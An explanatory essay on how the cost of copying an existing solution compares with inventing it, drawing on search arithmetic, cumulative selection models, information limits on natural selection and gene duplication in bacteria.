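# Imitation versus invention: the cost of copying existing solutions in evolution and culture

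## What it costs to invent a solution and to copy one

An inventor produces a working solution to a problem without access to an existing one, while an imitator, or copier, uses an existing solution or information about it. This distinction arises in biology when bacteria take up useful genes from their neighbours, in economics when a firm copies a rival's product, and in computer science when one AI model learns from the outputs of another. It also matters for estimating how hard intelligence is to build. Evolution took billions of years to produce intelligent animals, and some forecasters use the work it did to estimate how much work AI developers face. The accuracy of such estimates depends partly on how much of evolution's work developers don't have to repeat.

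The cost ratio is the cost of copying a solution divided by the cost of inventing it, with both in the same unit. A ratio of 0.01 means that copying costs one per cent as much as inventing. The ratio can exceed 1, since copying a solution can cost more than inventing one from scratch.

### Solutions and search

A solution is anything that meets some criterion, such as a code that opens a lock or a wing that keeps a bird in the air. Bickhard and Campbell (2003), in *Variations in Variation and Selection*, call this relation "fit" and ask how an otherwise unconstrained process could come to have it. The few possibilities they find are luck, prior guidance and selection. Luck is a poor explanation for fit that turns up regularly. Prior guidance must itself be explained by luck or earlier selection, so selection is the explanation that remains.

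Copying is a case of prior guidance. The copier's first attempt is good because someone or something else already made the bad ones. If Bickhard and Campbell are right, every copied solution originally came from a search, apart from those found by lucky accident. Their argument does not establish how long that search took.

A search produces candidates and tests them against the criterion. Variation produces the candidates, and selection keeps some and discards others. Neither needs a mind, and Bickhard and Campbell give the example of gravel on a road. Passing tyres throw the stones about in no particular direction, but a stone in the middle will move again and a stone at the edge mostly won't, so the gravel ends up along the edges. A search also needs to retain what it finds, and variation makes this harder. Crystals, for example, need some heat to form, so none can form at absolute zero,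 but they can't hold together in a solution that is too hot.

### What "blind" means

Donald Campbell (1916–1996), the American psychologist who co-wrote that paper, had proposed the idea of blind variation in a 1960 article on creative thought. He restated it in an essay that the journal Evolution and Cognition published in 1997, after his death. He argued that searchers are sensible to use any knowledge they have that points to the answer, but that doing so only draws on what they already knew. To gain new knowledge, they need trials that go "beyond the limits of foresight or prescience", and in that sense the trials are blind. Successful trials start out as blind as failed ones, and the environment determines which succeed.

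In *The Blind-Variation and Selective-Retention Theory of Creativity*, Simonton (2022) proposes that a variation is blind to the extent that its creator does not know beforehand how useful it will be. By this definition, solving an equation with the quadratic formula is not blind at all. Blind variations need not be random, let alone equally likely. Someone who tries the codes of a lock in order, 0000, 0001, 0002 and so on, follows a regular plan, but the plan does not bring the right code forward. Simonton lists such systematic search among the procedures that can generate blind variations. A psychologist who spent decades developing Campbell's theory, he had earlier equated "blind" with "random" and now calls that change unwarranted. He also concedes that Campbell offered examples and a few criteria where he needed a definition.

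Biologists have a stricter test for whether mutation is directed. In *Darwinian 'blind' hypothesis formation revisited* (2009), the philosopher Maria Kronfeldner takes a formal version of it from another philosopher, Elliott Sober. Suppose a gene has two forms, A and a. Let u be the probability that A mutates into a, and v the probability that a mutates back into A. Mutation is directed if u is larger than v *because* a makes the organism fitter. If u is larger for some other reason, the mutation is unequal but still undirected. Real mutation is very unequal. Rates differ across the genome, and ultraviolet light raises them. Kronfeldner calls one of Campbell's sentences misleading on this point, because it reads as though a helpful trial could never be more likely than an unhelpful one.

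She also shows that whether an idea counts as "blind" depends on the definition. Campbell later defined "blind" as "unjustified", meaning that nobody knows in advance whether the idea is worthwhile. An idea that comes from an engineer's good hunch is blind in this sense, because it may fail, but not in the biologists' sense, because the hunch makes useful ideas more likely to occur.

Blind variation here means trying changes without their usefulness making them any more likely to be tried. Someone guessing the code to a lock who favours low digits out of habit is searching unevenly but still blindly, unlike someone who starts with birth years because owners often choose them. People have long disagreed about whether human creativity is blind in this sense.

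Campbell's scheme also covers copying. He counted vision, thought and the passing on of beliefs through language as shortcuts that replace slow natural selection among organisms. He held that the knowledge in these shortcuts originally came from blind variation and selection. He added that every shortcut still involves some blind trial and error of its own, as following a recipe in an unfamiliar kitchen probably does.

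### The price of inventing

Suppose that each trial costs c and succeeds with probability p, whatever happened in the trials before it. Call the average number of trials up to the first success E. The searcher makes one trial for certain, and with probability 1 − p is then back at the start, so

E = 1 + (1 − p)E, which gives E = 1/p.

If each trial costs c and has a probability p of success, the average cost of invention is c/p. At $10 a trial and a one-in-a-thousand chance of success, the average is $10,000. Individual searches vary widely. When p is small, about 37 per cent of searchers still have no solution after 1/p trials, and about 5 per cent have none after 3/p trials.

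A computer experiment in *Imitative learning as a connector of collective brains* (2014) comes close to the formula. Its simulated agents had to solve a puzzle in which letters stand for digits, with 10! (3,628,800) possible assignments. Agents that searched independently needed a combined average of about 1.14 × 10! trials, or 4.1 million. The average exceeded 10! because the agents changed their assignment a little at a time, and each change had a 2 in 90 chance of undoing the previous one. Adding agents produced the solution sooner but did not change the combined number of trials.

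Counting only the successful inventor's attempts understates the work an invention took. If 100 people divide the 10,000 codes of a lock equally among themselves, the one who opens it will remember making about 50 tries, but the group will have made about 5,000.

The lock has four digits, so there are 10,000 possible codes, and each try takes five seconds. Picking codes at random and forgetting the failures would take 10,000 tries on average, as the formula predicts. A searcher who never repeats a code needs about half as many, because each failure removes one candidate. Any information about the code shortens the list further.

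| What the searcher knows | Codes left | Average tries | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 10,000 | about 5,000 | 6.9 hours |
| There is a 7 somewhere in the code | 3,439 | 1,720 | 2.4 hours |
| The first digit is 7 | 1,000 | about 500 | 42 minutes |
| The first three digits | 10 | 5.5 | 28 seconds |
| The whole code | 1 | 1 | 5 seconds |

In the rows in between, a searcher who has one digit from somebody else is partly copying and partly inventing, as in most real cases. The searchers in the second and third rows both know about a 7, but the one in the second row doesn't know its position, so the two rows differ by a factor of more than three.

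This lock is a hard case in that it gives no sign when three of the four digits are right. A search can be much faster when it gets feedback on partial success.

### The price of copying

The table makes copying look almost free: one try in place of 5,000, a cost ratio of 0.0002. But it starts the clock when the copier already has the code. In general a copier has four things to pay for:

cost of copying = finding a model + getting the information + adapting it + checking that it works.

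If finding the lock's owner and persuading them to share the code takes half an hour, copying takes 1,805 seconds, compared with 25,000 for searching. The ratio is now about 0.07, some 360 times higher than before, and all but 5 seconds of the copying time is spent getting the code.

A copied lock code needs no adaptation, because the same code works for everybody, but a firm that copies others may have to adjust its own practices to fit. *From Individual to Social Imitation* (2026) models firms that can search for improvements themselves or copy from others, each with a budget of 20 moves. Copying uses one move, and so does each step of repair afterwards, up to five. Repair is necessary because importing a bundle of practices leaves the firm's other practices "tuned to a configuration that no longer exists". The firm may adjust only those other practices, not the ones it has just copied.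 One adoption can therefore use six of its 20 moves.

The main version of the model includes no cost for working out which patterns to copy or for evaluating them. The paper therefore presents its results as the value of being able to deliberate, and does not claim that the benefits of copying outweigh its costs. Even without these costs, copying could fail. At the three smallest problem sizes, what the paper calls blind social imitation changed more of a firm's choices per move than any other strategy but produced no gain.

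Inventors have no existing solution to their problem, but they can usually draw on existing knowledge, and using it has a cost too. *Modeling the Dynamic Process of Inventions for Reducing Knowledge Search Costs* (2024) divides this cost into acquiring the knowledge, which includes learning it, and integrating it. According to the paper, searching through more knowledge can make innovation worse past some point, because the cost outgrows what the search adds. Few studies, it adds, have tried to quantify these costs. Because inventors usually start with some knowledge, the gap between inventor and copier is often narrower than in the lock example, where the inventor starts with nothing.

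### Three kinds of thing to copy

"Copying a solution" covers at least three activities, and they leave the copier with very different amounts of work.

One can copy the finished thing, which takes little effort where machinery exists to duplicate it but can take a great deal elsewhere. A computer can duplicate a file whose contents its owner does not understand, and the duplicate works as well as the original. A potter who wants to copy the glaze on somebody else's bowl can compare each test piece with the bowl. But the bowl does not show how hot the kiln was or what went into the glaze before firing, so the potter has to find these out by trial.

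A potter who copies the recipe, meaning the steps that produce the thing, knows the ingredients and the temperature. The remaining work is mostly adapting the recipe to different clay and a different kiln, and checking the result. Psych Safety's *The Architecture of Complexity*, a summary of the economist Herbert Simon's essay of the same name, describes his related distinction between state descriptions, such as blueprints, and process descriptions, such as recipes. A blueprint shows what the result should look like, but the builder must still work out how to make it.

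A person may also learn only that a solution exists. A potter, for example, may hear that someone has made a glaze of the colour she wants. This seems to help very little, because it rules out no ingredients, just as knowing that a combination lock can be opened rules out no codes.

Knowing that a solution exists can still determine whether anybody searches for it. Simonton distinguishes exploration, where the searcher does not know whether any candidate will work, from elimination, where the searcher knows that at least one will. A palaeontologist digging for fossils at an untested site is exploring. An empty trench rules out one spot, but it is also a reason to suspect that there is nothing to find. James Watson was eliminating when he fitted together models of the four DNA bases. He knew that one of four available combinations had to be right, so each started with a one in four chance,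 and each one that did not fit made the remaining ones likelier.

Suppose the box behind the lock holds $500 and the searcher values an hour at $20. If the lock certainly works, finding the code costs $139 on average, so the search is well worth making. But if the mechanism has probably rusted solid, with only one chance in ten that any code will open it, the search takes 13.2 hours on average, because a rusted lock means trying every code. That costs $264 for an expected return of $50. Stopping early does not help, since even the first try costs nearly three cents and returns half a cent on average, so a sensible searcher would not start. If a neighbour then mentions having opened the same lock that morning, without giving the code, the search becomes worth making, even though finding the code still takes about 5,000 tries on average.

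News that someone has solved a problem usually includes more than the fact that a solution exists. People who hear that a neighbour opened a lock in one morning also learn that it can be done that quickly, and a rumour about a glaze may include the name of the town it comes from.

### Who pays, and in what unit

A solution has to be invented only once, but each copy adds its own cost. If the search costs I and each copy costs K, the total for one inventor and n copiers is I + nK. With the lock and the half-hour conversation, a hundred copiers spend about 50 hours, on top of the original seven. If each had searched separately, they would have spent 694 hours. The saving grows with every copier, while the cost ratio, K/I, stays the same because it compares a single copy with a single invention.

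I and K often fall on different people. The finder of the code spent seven hours on it, and the next person gets in after half an hour of conversation. Whether the finder gets anything back depends on arrangements outside the model, such as secrecy or a fee. A fee is a cost to the copier and income to the inventor, so the ratio a copier faces can be much higher than the ratio for everyone combined.

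The natural unit for measuring a search also depends on the case, and may be generations, deaths, hours, money or FLOP (the number of arithmetic operations a computer performs). A failed trial may kill an animal in natural selection but takes a few seconds of thought in someone's head, and there is no fixed rate for converting one into the other.

The ratio can change with the unit, even for the same copy. Suppose a locksmith will supply the code for $100, and getting it takes ten minutes. The copy then takes about 2 per cent of the time the search would have taken. With time still valued at $20 an hour, the copy costs $103 and the search $139, a ratio of 74 per cent. Economists have measured such ratios for industrial products, and there too the ratio in months may differ from the ratio in dollars.

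## How long blind search takes when selection keeps what works

The lock in the previous section didn't indicate when three of its four digits were right, and a searcher who picked codes at random needed 10,000 tries on average. Suppose each wheel instead clicks when it reaches its correct digit. The searcher can then leave that wheel alone and keep spinning the others at random, and the lock opens after about 20 tries on average. The spins are still blind, but the searcher saves time by keeping each partial improvement and searching onward from it, a process called cumulative selection.

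Cumulative selection reduces the effort needed to invent a solution but not the effort needed to copy one, so it narrows the gap between them. How much the gap narrows depends on whether partial solutions are useful.

### Three waiting times

In *Adaptation by Cumulative Selection*, Arthur (2026) calculates how long it takes to find a target of L letters from an alphabet of b letters. In each round, a wrong letter changes with probability μ, the mutation rate, and is then equally likely to become any of the b letters, so it becomes correct with probability p = μ/b. For a lock with ten digits on each wheel, where every unsolved wheel spins each round, μ is 1 and p is 1/10.

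Without selection, all the letters have to come right in the same round. A random sequence matches the target with probability 1/b^L, so the average wait is

T = b^L.

Each extra letter multiplies the time by b.

Suppose instead that selection keeps correct letters, but only in a fixed order, so that the second letter counts for nothing until the first is right. Each letter then takes 1/p rounds on average, and L of them take about L/p. The exact figure is slightly lower, because several letters sometimes come right together:

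T = L/p − (L − 1).

If selection keeps correct letters in any order, the search is faster still. While d letters are wrong, the chance that one of them comes right in the next round is about dp, so the next success takes about 1/(dp) rounds. Adding up these waits from d = L down to d = 1 gives

T ≈ (1/p)(1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/L) ≈ (ln L + 0.577)/p.

Progress is quick at first, when many letters are still wrong, and slow at the end. The last letter alone takes 1/p rounds.

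### Dawkins's weasel

The best-known example comes from the biologist Richard Dawkins. In his 1986 book The Blind Watchmaker, he imagined a monkey trying to type a line from Hamlet, "Methinks it is like a weasel". The line has 28 characters including spaces, and the monkey's keyboard has 26 capital letters and a space bar. There are 27^28 possible strings of that length, or about 10^40.

| What selection keeps | Rounds for the four-digit lock | Rounds for the weasel line |
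|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 10,000 | about 10^40 |
| Correct characters, in a fixed order | 37 | 729 |
| Correct characters, in any order | about 20 | about 106 |

Arthur makes a similar comparison for the same line without its spaces. At one guess per second, random guessing would take 10^25 years, while guessing the letters in order and keeping each correct one would take about ten minutes.

Someone who copies the line from a book needs one try. The ratio of tries needed to copy the line to tries needed to invent it is then about 10^−40 if the inventor has to guess the whole line at once, but roughly one in a hundred if the inventor can keep each correct character. Two people who agree on how many tries copying takes could therefore disagree about the ratio by 38 orders of magnitude because they assume different kinds of search.

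In the any-order search, each character needs 27 spins on average, so the line needs 756, the same as when a searcher works on one character at a time. Working on all the characters at once takes fewer rounds but the same number of spins. For a species, a round is something like a generation, and a large population can test many mutations in each.

Dawkins's own program bred many imperfect copies of the phrase in each generation and kept the one closest to the target. In one run he printed, it reached the target in generation 43. That number can't be compared with the rounds in the table, because each generation tested many copies.

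### What the example assumes

Dawkins warned that the program is misleading in one respect, because it compares each phrase with a distant target, whereas natural selection has no target and favours only what helps an organism survive and reproduce now. Arthur answers that the model starts from something complicated that exists and estimates how long random changes would have taken to reach it. The target then stands for a single peak in a fitness landscape, a map from each possible design to how well it does, with similar designs placed near each other.

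A bigger assumption is that every correct character helps, whatever the others are. Arthur illustrates the difficulty with a word puzzle. If the intermediate steps can be any string, HEAD becomes TAIL in four changes: TEAD, TAAD, TAID, TAIL. If each step has to be a real word, one possible route takes five changes, because one letter has to change twice: HEAL, TEAL, TELL, TALL, TAIL. Some pairs of words have no such route. Organisms face the stricter rule, because each intermediate form has to be able to survive.

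The formulas also assume that a correct letter never changes. If a correct letter mutates with probability ν per round, the any-order search works only while ν is below about μ/((b − 1)(L − 1)). For the weasel line, with μ = 1, the limit is 1 in 702. At that rate, one character is wrong on average at any moment, and at much higher rates the complete line almost never appears.

The formulas also leave out the time a useful mutation takes to spread through a population. In standard models, that time grows with the logarithm of the population size for a beneficial mutation and in proportion to the population size for a neutral one.

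### A whole genome at once

Wilf and Ewens (2010), in *There's plenty of time for evolution*, prove a more exact version of the any-order result. With an alphabet of K letters, and a searcher who guesses every wrong letter afresh in each round, the average number of rounds is very nearly

(ln L + 0.577)/ln(K/(K − 1)) + 1/2.

For large K, the average number of rounds grows roughly as K log L. A single letter is still wrong after r rounds with probability (1 − 1/K)^r, so all L letters are right by then with probability (1 − (1 − 1/K)^r)^L. The average is the sum, over r ≥ 0, of the probability that at least one letter is still wrong. With K = 40, about half of the remaining wrong letters become right every 27 rounds, so doubling the length of the word adds only about 27 rounds.

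In their main example, each "letter" is one of L = 20,000 genes, and the population has a million births a year. Each newborn has about five new mutations in genes or the regions that regulate them, which comes to 250 per gene per year. They guess that one mutation in 10,000 is an improvement, so a given gene has about a 1 in 40 chance of improving in any year. With K = 40, the formula gives about 414 rounds (the paper's figure of 390 leaves out the constant). If all the improvements had to appear in the same round, the search would take 40^20,000 rounds, a number with more than 32,000 digits.

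If a round in this example is literally one year, a species would replace 20,000 genes in four centuries, which no species does. The calculation omits the time each improvement takes to spread, and Wilf and Ewens add that chance eliminates many favourable mutations before they spread. They were answering the objection that evolution needs K^L trials, and their answer is sound if each gene can improve independently of the others.

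### When most of the landscape is flat

Chatterjee, Pavlogiannis and colleagues consider a much less helpful landscape in *The Time Scale of Evolutionary Innovation* (2014). A population searches for a new function among DNA sequences of L letters. The target consists of one central sequence and every sequence that differs from it in at most a fraction c of its positions. All sequences outside the target are equally fit, so selection favours none of them and the population drifts from one to the next by single random mutations.

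Such a target can contain about 10^18 sequences when L = 100 and c = 0.1. Even so, Chatterjee and colleagues prove that the average discovery time grows exponentially with L if c is below 3/4, and no faster than L² otherwise.

The threshold comes from counting mutations. Suppose that i letters differ from the central sequence. Each of these wrong letters has exactly one correct replacement, so i of the possible mutations bring the sequence closer. Each of the L − i correct letters has three wrong replacements, so 3(L − i) mutations take it further away. The remaining 2i swap one wrong letter for another. The odds of moving away rather than closer are therefore

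3(L − i)/i,

and these are even when i is three quarters of L. A random sequence starts near that point, since a random DNA letter is wrong three times out of four. If it drifts closer than that, the odds turn against it. With half the letters right, a step away is three times as likely as a step closer, and with two thirds right it is six times as likely.

The paper's supplement, *Detailed proofs for “The time scale of evolutionary innovation”*, gives average discovery times, which the researchers extrapolated from shorter sequences:

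| Share of letters that may be wrong | Steps for L = 100 | Steps for L = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| One third | 10^18 | 6 × 10^170 |
| One half | 7 × 10^7 | 10^65 |
| Three quarters | 183 | 2,666 |

The average bacterial gene is about 1,000 letters long, and the researchers estimate that bacteria have had at most 10^14 generations. Even if the target allows half the letters to be wrong, only about one sequence in 10^64 of that length falls inside it. The search has to find the target by luck, much as the monkey has to type the whole line by luck.

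A fitness slope leading up to the target helps only if the population can find the slope. In one calculation, each correct letter raises fitness by 1 per cent, but only in sequences with at least half their letters right. Populations of 1,000 or more take about 10^65 steps to discover the target, whether it allows one letter in six to be wrong or one in twelve. They spend nearly all of those steps finding the bottom of the slope.

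If the slope covers the whole landscape, the search can be fast. Chatterjee and colleagues show that the time is then polynomial in L, meaning that it grows no faster than some fixed power of L, provided that

c(1 + r^(N − 1)/3) ≥ 1,

where r is the factor by which each correct letter multiplies fitness and N is the size of the population. With r = 1.01 and a population of 100, the target must still allow 53 per cent of letters to be wrong. With a population of 1,000, it need allow only about one in 7,000. Small populations lose many slightly useful mutations by chance, so a gentle slope guides them poorly.

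Running many searches in parallel does not help enough when the fitness landscape is flat. If 10^24 independent populations each ran for 10^14 generations, they would take 10^38 steps in total. One search needs 10^65 steps on average, and the chance that any of the populations succeeds is below one in 10^26. Arthur makes the same point with letters. A billion random tries with a 26-letter alphabet can find a sequence of about six letters, and a billion individuals making a billion tries each can find one of about twelve.

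Recombination, the mixing of two parents' genes in their offspring, does not rescue it either. In the most favourable model that the supplement cites, recombination speeds the search up by a factor proportional to the population size times L. For a million individuals and L = 1,000, dividing 10^65 by that product leaves 10^56. Scattering more targets around the landscape also helps less than one might expect. For m randomly placed targets, the discovery time is very likely to be at least

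exp(2(3/4 − c)²L)/m.

With L = 1,000 and c = 1/2, that is about 10^54/m, so even 10^30 targets leave at least 10^24 steps.

How far this applies to living things depends on whether their landscapes are flat. The biologist Claus Wilke thinks they generally are not. In *A critique of Chatterjee et al., The Time Scale of Evolutionary Innovation* (2014), he accepts the mathematics but objects that, by choosing the landscape, one can build a model with almost any search time, from logarithmic to exponential. He cites laboratory bacteria and computer simulations that evolved complicated new functions in thousands of generations. He also cites an estimate that 18 human genes arose from non-coding DNA after the human and chimpanzee lineages split.

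Chatterjee and colleagues agree that evolution finds new functions, and attribute this to repeated restarts from sequences already near a target. Wilke calls this a tautology, equivalent to saying that evolution succeeds on landscapes where it can succeed. That seems a little harsh, since the theorems do rule out some searches. If working sequences were isolated on a flat fitness landscape, neither the age of the Earth nor the number of bacteria on it would be enough to find them from a random start. Nobody has measured in general how close working sequences lie to one another, and Wilke considers this the main open problem.

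### Chaitin's evolving programs

In these models a mutation changes one letter at a time, or each letter separately. The mathematician Gregory Chaitin's model allows much larger changes. Martin-Delgado (2011) describes it in *On Quantum Effects in a Theory of Biological Evolution*. An organism is a computer program, and a mutation is another program that rewrites it. A mutation that flips every bit of the organism can be as simple as one that flips a single bit.

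The organisms compete to estimate a number called Ω, the probability that a program whose bits come from coin tosses will eventually stop. No program can compute all the digits of Ω, so there is always room for improvement. Each organism contains an estimate that is too low. A mutation adds 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 or some smaller power of one half to the estimate, and selection keeps the result if it is still below Ω. Chaitin compares three ways of reaching N correct binary digits:

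| Method | Mutations tried | For N = 1,000, ignoring constant factors |
|---|---|---|
| Exhaustive search through all organisms | about 2^N | 10^301 |
| Informed choice of mutations | about N | 1,000 |
| Random mutations with cumulative selection | between N² and N³ | a million to a billion |

The informed searcher tries 1/2 first, then 1/4, then 1/8, and each trial settles one digit. Chaitin calls this intelligent design. A blind searcher has to wait for a random program to specify the right addition. The probability of this is roughly 1/(k(log k)²) for the kth addition, so the waits for N digits add up to about N²(log N)² trials. *Emergence and algorithmic information dynamics of systems and observers* (2021) states this bound and reports that it also holds for programs with a limited running time.

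Knowing which mutation to try next speeds up the search here by a factor of a thousand to a million, far less than the factor of about 10^295 from cumulative selection alone. But the model is a long way from biology. Checking whether an estimate is still below Ω requires knowing which programs stop, and no program can work that out in general, so Chaitin has to assume an "oracle" that supplies the answers.

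The result also depends on how likely each mutation is. The search would take exponential time if every mutation were equally likely, according to *Algorithmically probable mutations reproduce aspects of evolution such as convergence rate* (Hernández-Orozco, Kiani and Zenil, 2017). Chaitin's mutations are programs generated by coin tosses, which produce short programs far more often than long ones. Simple changes are therefore the most common, although mutation is still blind.

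Hernández-Orozco and colleagues tried a computable approximation on grids of zeros and ones, with selection for resemblance to a target grid. Favouring simple mutations sped up the search in artificial and small biological examples. They expected the advantage to shrink as the target became less regular, and they note that a preference for simplicity hinders the search when selection rewards randomness. Their count excludes the time spent calculating the mutation probabilities, the step that takes the most computation.

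### How much selection can add in a generation

Even when useful mutations are plentiful, selection may be slow to establish them. For a better version of a gene to replace an old one, carriers of the old version must die or leave fewer offspring. In 1957, the British geneticist J. B. S. Haldane estimated that the total loss for each replacement is about 30 times the size of the population, whatever the strength of selection. If a species can withstand losing a tenth of each generation in this way, it completes one replacement every 300 generations. The 20,000 replacements in Wilf and Ewens's example would then take six million generations.

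Other researchers have expressed the limit in bits, where one bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question. Motoo Kimura was among the first to treat natural selection as a process of obtaining information about the environment, according to *On Non-Random Mating, Adaptive Evolution, and Information Theory*. In 1961 he put the maximum at one bit per generation for a population that doubles each generation before selection. Selection then halves the population to its original size, which amounts to one yes-or-no choice.

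In *A Speed Limit for Evolution*, Worden (2022) defends a similar limit that he derived in 1995. If each pair of parents has n offspring on average, selection can add at most about log2(n/2) bits per generation over the long run. The limit is one bit for four offspring and about 2.3 bits for ten. Worden counts only information that shows in an organism's body or behaviour. For example, a species gains one bit when it goes from half blue-eyed and half brown-eyed to all blue-eyed, or when the spread of its body weights halves.

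In 1999 the physicist David MacKay reached a very different result for species that reproduce sexually. His model gives each individual a genome of G bits, each either good or bad, and fitness is the number of good bits. The population doubles every generation and the fitter half survives. The population gains about one bit per generation with mutation alone, but on the order of √G bits with recombination, which means thousands for a genome of 10^8 bits.

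Sex matters in this model because it renews the variation that selection uses up. If the bits start out random, the number of good ones varies between individuals with a standard deviation of √G/2, or 5,000 for that genome. Removing the worse half of the population raises the average by about 0.8 standard deviations, or 4,000 good bits. Without sex, each child inherits one parent's whole genome, apart from new mutations. Good bits from different family lines cannot be combined, so after a few generations the best line has taken over and further progress depends on new mutations. With sex, recombination shuffles the parents' bits, so some children get more good ones than their parents' average, which restores the variation selection acts on.

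Worden objects that MacKay never properly defines the information gained, since only an observer who already knew which bits were good could count them. His main objection is to treating fitness as a sum over bits. He argues that fitness is at the very least a product of many factors, because how a protein folds is not a sum of separate contributions from its amino acids, and a chain of reactions in a cell stops if one enzyme fails.

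MacKay's result would change little if fitness were a product of positive factors instead of a sum. His selection uses only the ranking of individuals, and a product gives the same ranking as the sum of the factors' logarithms. The more serious problem is that some parts are useless without others.

Worden imagines a new sense organ that requires 40 bits and raises fitness by 20 per cent, evolving in ten stages of 4 bits and 2 per cent each. About one individual in 16 has the right 4 bits by chance, and with a 2 per cent advantage their descendants take about 130 generations to become half the population. Ten stages in succession take 1,300 generations, a rate of 0.03 bits per generation. Worden can think of no way for sex to speed this up. But if each stage were useful by itself, a sexual population could spread all ten at the same time and finish in little more than 130 generations. If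 each stage is useless before the previous one is in place, they have to spread one after another. The disagreement therefore depends largely on whether the parts of an organ can evolve in any order or only in a particular one, which probably differs from organ to organ.

Hledík, Barton and Tkačik (2022), in *Accumulation and maintenance of information in evolution*, prove a more general limit. They measure information by how far selection shifts the probabilities of evolutionary outcomes away from what mutation and chance would produce. If u is an outcome with probability ψ(u) under selection and φ(u) without it, the information in bits is

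D = Σ ψ(u) log2(ψ(u)/φ(u)).

When selection completely determines n letters of DNA and leaves the others random, D is 2n bits, because choosing one letter out of four takes two bits. D can rise by at most kNC per generation, where N is the population size and C is the cost of selection, a measure of how much fitness varies between individuals. The factor k is 1 for asexual reproduction and 2 when selection acts on both parents.

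This limit is much looser than one bit. For a population of 10,000 with C = 0.01 bits, it is 100 bits per generation without sex and 200 with it. Real gains may be far smaller. The limit applies to all the changes selection makes to genotype frequencies in a population. Hledík and colleagues show that a genotype cannot contain more information than those changes do, and that an organism's traits cannot contain more than its genotype. They also find that selection gains the most bits for a given variation in fitness when it acts weakly on each of many genes.

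The choice of limit affects estimates of how much evolution could have contributed to the brain's design. Worden estimates that animals have gone through about 100 million generations since brains evolved. If a tenth of a bit per generation went into the brain, its inherited design contains at most 10 million bits, little more than a megabyte. He also concludes that the past two million years, when the human brain grew rapidly, added at most a few per cent to that design. Both figures depend on his limit of about one bit per generation. Hledík and colleagues prove a looser bound, which would allow much larger figures.

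## How living things reuse solutions instead of evolving them again

A bacterium copies its whole genome when it divides. The genome of Escherichia coli, a common gut bacterium, has about 4.6 million letters of DNA, or some 9 million bits, and a fast-growing cell copies it in about 40 minutes. By Kimura's estimate, selection adds at most one bit per generation to a population that doubles each generation. Many of the 9 million bits are probably useless, but a new cell inherits far more useful information than selection could add over thousands of generations.

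Inheritance alone gives offspring only what their parents had. Living things can also duplicate genes within a genome, mix their genes with those of relatives, and take up genes from other strains or species. How long a new ability takes to evolve depends heavily on how much of it can come from genes gained in these ways.

### Spare copies of genes

Errors in copying DNA sometimes leave a genome with two copies of a gene. The geneticist Susumu Ohno proposed that one copy can keep doing the original job while the other accumulates mutations and may take on a new one. A new gene that arises this way evolves from a sequence that already had a function.

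Spare copies can also slow evolution, since one improved copy among many may make little difference. Caudo, Miotto and colleagues (2026), in *How genome redundancy can promote evolutionary innovation*, simulated populations whose members carried between 1 and 100 copies of a gene. When a trait was the average of all the copies and offspring inherited their mother's whole set, populations with many copies took up to six times as long to settle as they did under the model's other rules. Extra copies helped when only the best copy counted.

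An experiment with the bacterium *Pseudomonas aeruginosa* suggests that duplicate genes matter most for evolving new abilities. In *The Genomic Basis of Evolutionary Innovation in Pseudomonas aeruginosa*, Toll-Riera, San Millan and colleagues (2016) grew 380 populations for about 140 generations, four on each of 95 nutrients. Growth sped up in 64 per cent of populations on nutrients that the ancestor could already use, and in 52 per cent on those it could barely use. Mutations in genes that already had a duplicate were common when bacteria gained a new ability but not when they improved an old one. Where the duplicate was a close match, such mutations also did less harm to growth on the other 94 nutrients, as expected if the unchanged copy still performed the original function.

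New duplications helped too. On one nutrient, all four sequenced clones (each the descendants of a single cell) had disabled a gene that suppressed a set of transport genes, and then duplicated the whole set.

### The regeneration process

Chatterjee and colleagues propose that duplication lets evolution avoid the exponential search times described in the previous section. Their "regeneration process" has two conditions. First, every search starts at most k mutations from the target, where k does not grow with the sequence length, L. Second, a mechanism such as gene duplication keeps producing new starting sequences at that distance.

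Suppose that a gene of 1,000 letters would do a new job if two particular letters changed, and that a cell has a spare copy of it which selection ignores. The spare copy can mutate in 3,000 ways, since each letter has three alternatives. Two of these mutations help, so the first mutation is a useful one with probability 2/3,000. The next one then completes the job with probability 1/3,000. The copy therefore goes straight to the target about once in 4.5 million attempts. In general, the probability is

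k!/(3L)^k.

Nearly all copies miss the target, because with two letters wrong out of 1,000, a step away from it is about 1,500 times as likely as a step towards it. A copy that drifts away takes exponentially long to come back. These copies dominate the average, so the average time for a single search is still exponential in L, even though it starts two letters from the target.

Waiting for a lost copy is hopeless, but each new duplicate has the same one-in-4.5-million chance as the last. In slides titled *Time scales of evolutionary trajectories w.r.t sequence length* (2014), Pavlogiannis, one of the researchers behind the proposal, gives a bound on how many are enough. Leaving out constant factors, each start reaches the target in k steps with probability at least L^(−k). The probability that L^(k+1) starts all fail is then at most

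(1 − L^(−k))^(L^(k+1)) ≤ e^(−L).

So the probability that at least one of L^(k+1) starts succeeds is at least 1 − e^(−L), and the expected time is of the order of L^(k+1)/u, where u is the mutation rate. For the gene above, the bound is a billion starts. The bound grows as a fixed power of L and holds even without help from selection along the way.

A polynomial number can still be enormous, as the average number of fresh copies for a 1,000-letter gene with a single target sequence shows:

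| Mutations needed (k) | Fresh copies needed on average |
|---|---|
| 1 | 3,000 |
| 2 | 4.5 million |
| 3 | 4.5 billion |
| 5 | 2 × 10^15 |
| 10 | 1.6 × 10^28 |

A large bacterial population might manage two or three mutations this way, but hardly ten.

Wilke regards the argument as a tautology and objects that it assumes the target lies near the sequences that duplication produces. He adds that duplication isn't essential, because a population on a fitness peak close to the target also steadily produces mutants, each of which is a fresh start. Both points seem right. The bound gives the number of attempts only once k is known, and k has to be determined from biological evidence.

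### Growth on citrate

In one well-studied case, the distance was very short. E. coli normally cannot grow on citrate, the salt of citric acid, when oxygen is present. It has a gene, citT, for a protein that carries citrate into the cell, but the gene is active only when oxygen is absent.

The biologist Richard Lenski began a long-term experiment with twelve populations of E. coli in 1988. Every day his group moves a hundredth of each culture into fresh medium, where the cells go through about 6.6 generations before their food runs out. Every 500 generations the group freezes a sample, which it can later revive. The medium contains a little glucose for the cells to live on and about twelve times as many molecules of citrate to help them take up iron. After about 31,000 generations, some cells in one population began to feed on the citrate, though only weakly.

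Blount, Barrick and colleagues, in *Genomic analysis of a key innovation in an experimental Escherichia coli population* (2012), traced the change to a duplicated stretch of 2,933 DNA letters, with the two copies end to end. The duplication joined two parts the cell already had, placing one copy of the citT gene behind a neighbouring gene's promoter, the place where a cell starts reading a gene. That promoter works when oxygen is present, so the cell now made the citrate carrier in those conditions.

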